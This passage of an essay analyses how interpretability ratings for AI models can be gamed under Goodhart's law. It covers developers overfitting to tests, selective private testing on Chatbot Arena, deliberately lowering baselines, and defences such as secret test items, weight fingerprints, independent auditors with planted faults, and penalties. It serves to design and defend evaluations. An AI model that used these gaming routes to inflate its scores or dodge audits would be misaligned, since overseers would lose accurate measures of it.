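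This doesn't show that Google wrote the report to satisfy an index, because a company may instead publish a vague document to protect trade secrets or save staff time. The Foundation Model Transparency Index reduces the problem by setting a standard for each disclosure. But stricter standards require more judgment from scorers, which gives them more to disagree about.

### When optimizing a score brings real gains

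Despite Goodhart's law, trying to raise a score can be useful. Engineers reduced car emissions partly by working towards official tests, though some of them cheated on those tests. Whether optimization helps depends on how the measure M differs from the goal G. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) distinguishes three cases. Optimization remains useful in the benign case, eventually becomes useless in the weak case, and does harm in the strong case. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the simple case M = G + ξ, where ξ is the discrepancy between the two. If ξ follows a normal distribution, the law is weak. If very large discrepancies are common enough, and more common than very large values of G, M and G can be negatively correlated among the models with the highest scores.

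Suppose a developer tries 1,000 versions of a model whose true interpretability varies with a standard deviation of 0.05, and a flaw in the test adds 0.30 to the scores of ten of them. The best of the other 990 will score only about 0.16 above average, so one of the ten will almost certainly come first. Without the flaw, choosing the highest-scoring version would have worked well. Finding and removing rare, large errors therefore matters more than making a score slightly more precise.

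Researchers can test whether a gain in score is real by checking measures that the developer did not train on. Suppose that among ordinary models, auditors find 6 percentage points more of the planted faults for each additional 0.10 in score, and a developer then raises its model's score by 0.10. If auditors find 6 points more in that model, the gain is probably real. If they find 2 points more, the developer has achieved about a third of the expected benefit. If they find no more, only the score has improved.

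Weight-sparse training, which forces most of a model's weights to zero, does fairly well on this test. Gao and colleagues found smaller circuits in sparse models, which is weak evidence alone because removing weights removes edges even if a circuit has just as many parts. But they also used a circuit to correctly predict when the model would fail, and sparse models did better on Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's later measure of single weights. That measure is not fully independent, since a sparse model's weights may have narrower effects just because each part has few connections.

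Gao and colleagues also found that making a model of fixed size sparser produced smaller circuits but worse predictions. When they held the number of nonzero weights constant, a larger model had both smaller circuits and better predictions. They have not yet managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, which is far below the size of commercial models.

In *Sparse but not Simpler*, Zhang (2026) removed weights from vision models that others had already trained. The circuits had about 2.5 times fewer edges, but single neurons did not systematically become more selective, SAE features did not become easier to interpret, and explanations of which inputs mattered did not become more faithful. This does not contradict Gao and colleagues, because a model that is sparse throughout training may develop a different internal structure from one that loses weights afterwards.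 But it shows that circuits can have fewer edges without the model improving on these other measures.

In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori replicated the main results on sparse language models but also found evidence that the small circuits do not match the models' true computations. If so, part of the improvement is only in how readable the circuits look. The case for weight-sparse training would be much stronger if auditors found more unfamiliar faults in sparse models than in equally capable dense ones.

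*The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) defends training for interpretability more generally. It derives conditions that a model should meet for a given user. One is that the output must not change if the concepts the user understands stay the same. Each condition is both a measure and something to build into the model, and the researchers report language models that meet the conditions and perform as well as opaque equivalents. A model whose architecture guarantees such a condition deserves a perfect score on it. But whether the model and the user mean the same thing by a concept still has to be tested on examples, and a developer could overfit to those as with any other test.

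The choice of untrained measure therefore matters. *Better Call Reward* concludes that a diagnostic must be structurally independent of the proxy it monitors, and the failure of its own diagnostic supports this. The measure must also improve when there is a real gain. MMLU meets the first condition for Arena data but may not meet the second. For an interpretability score built on explanations of features, a better choice is how well human auditors find planted faults, although this costs far more and the planted faults still have to resemble the ones that matter.

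### Defences and their costs

The simplest defence is to take choices away from the developer. A rating organization can fix the corpora, explainers and SAE training procedure before it sees any model, and publish the result of every attempt. Singh and colleagues recommend that Chatbot Arena ban withdrawing scores and set a public limit on private testing, such as three versions at a time. They accept that companies have good reasons to test unfinished models. If every score had to be made public, some companies would test later or less often. Fixed settings also become outdated as tools improve.

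The organization could make tuning harder by keeping its corpora and planted faults secret and replacing them every round. It would then have to show that scores from different rounds are comparable, usually by repeating some items, and the repeated items could leak. Secrecy would also make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes in the test. Newly written items may also repeat old ones. Chatbot Arena's users constantly write new prompts, yet 7.3 percent of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January 2025.

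Keeping the test secret also fails if the developer runs it on its own computers. Companies that served their models to Chatbot Arena through their own systems could record every prompt those models received. An interpretability tester would do better to run the model on separate, secure computers.

The tester should score the weights that customers use. Singh and colleagues found no guarantee that a model on the leaderboard was the version available to the public. A tester could record a fingerprint of the weights, a short code that changes if any weight changes, and later check it against the deployed model. But companies update their models often, and every update would need a new score, which could be very expensive for a large model because it means training several SAEs each time. A regulator could allow small updates without a full retest, but would then have to define "small" in a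 way that developers couldn't exploit.

Both defences need someone with inside access. Independent assessors could inspect activations, choose what to test and talk to the engineers, so they could notice if the developer had trained on the test. But few people have the skills to do this, and the developer would have to trust them with its most valuable files. Assessors can also lose their independence, especially if the developer pays them or can end their access.

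An interpretability rating would need protection from pressure inside the rating organization as well as from developers. The World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations make it to run a company, illustrates the risk. In 2021, investigators from the law firm WilmerHale concluded that staff had changed China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior managers, while the Bank was seeking its member countries' support for more capital. China ranked 78th in the published report and would have ranked 85th without the changes. At least one of the managers rejected the investigators' conclusions. The Bank stopped publishing the report in September 2021. Letting a second laboratory repeat a random sample of the scores would help, but it would give more people access to the models.

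Published baselines, such as the score of a randomized copy of the model, are a good defence against high scores that carry no information, but they add work to every test. If the rating is the score minus the baseline, they also give developers an incentive to lower the baseline. For example, if the rating measured how much explanations help auditors, a developer could raise it by making the model harder to audit without them. Publishing both numbers would show whether a higher rating came from a higher score or a lower baseline.

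None of these measures deals with outright lying, so a rating also needs penalties. Columbia, for example, lost its place in the ranking and in 2025 agreed to pay $9 million to settle a lawsuit by former students. If a false score is worth $5 million to a company and auditors detect one in ten, the penalty must exceed $50 million to make cheating unprofitable on average. Penalties that large require a fair way to separate fraud from honest error, which is difficult when a score can change with the random seed. They can also drive companies away from a voluntary rating. Most companies already decline to submit reports to the transparency index, which has no penalties, so heavy fines would probably work only where the law requires companies to take part.

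In *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, Manheim (2020) considers some forms of Goodhart's law unavoidable because of the nature of metrics. How much a rating organization should spend on defences therefore depends on how people use the score. A researcher comparing two SAEs may need only fixed settings and a baseline. A regulator that licenses models needs private tests on the deployed weights and has to keep checking whether auditors are still better at finding faults in models with higher scores.
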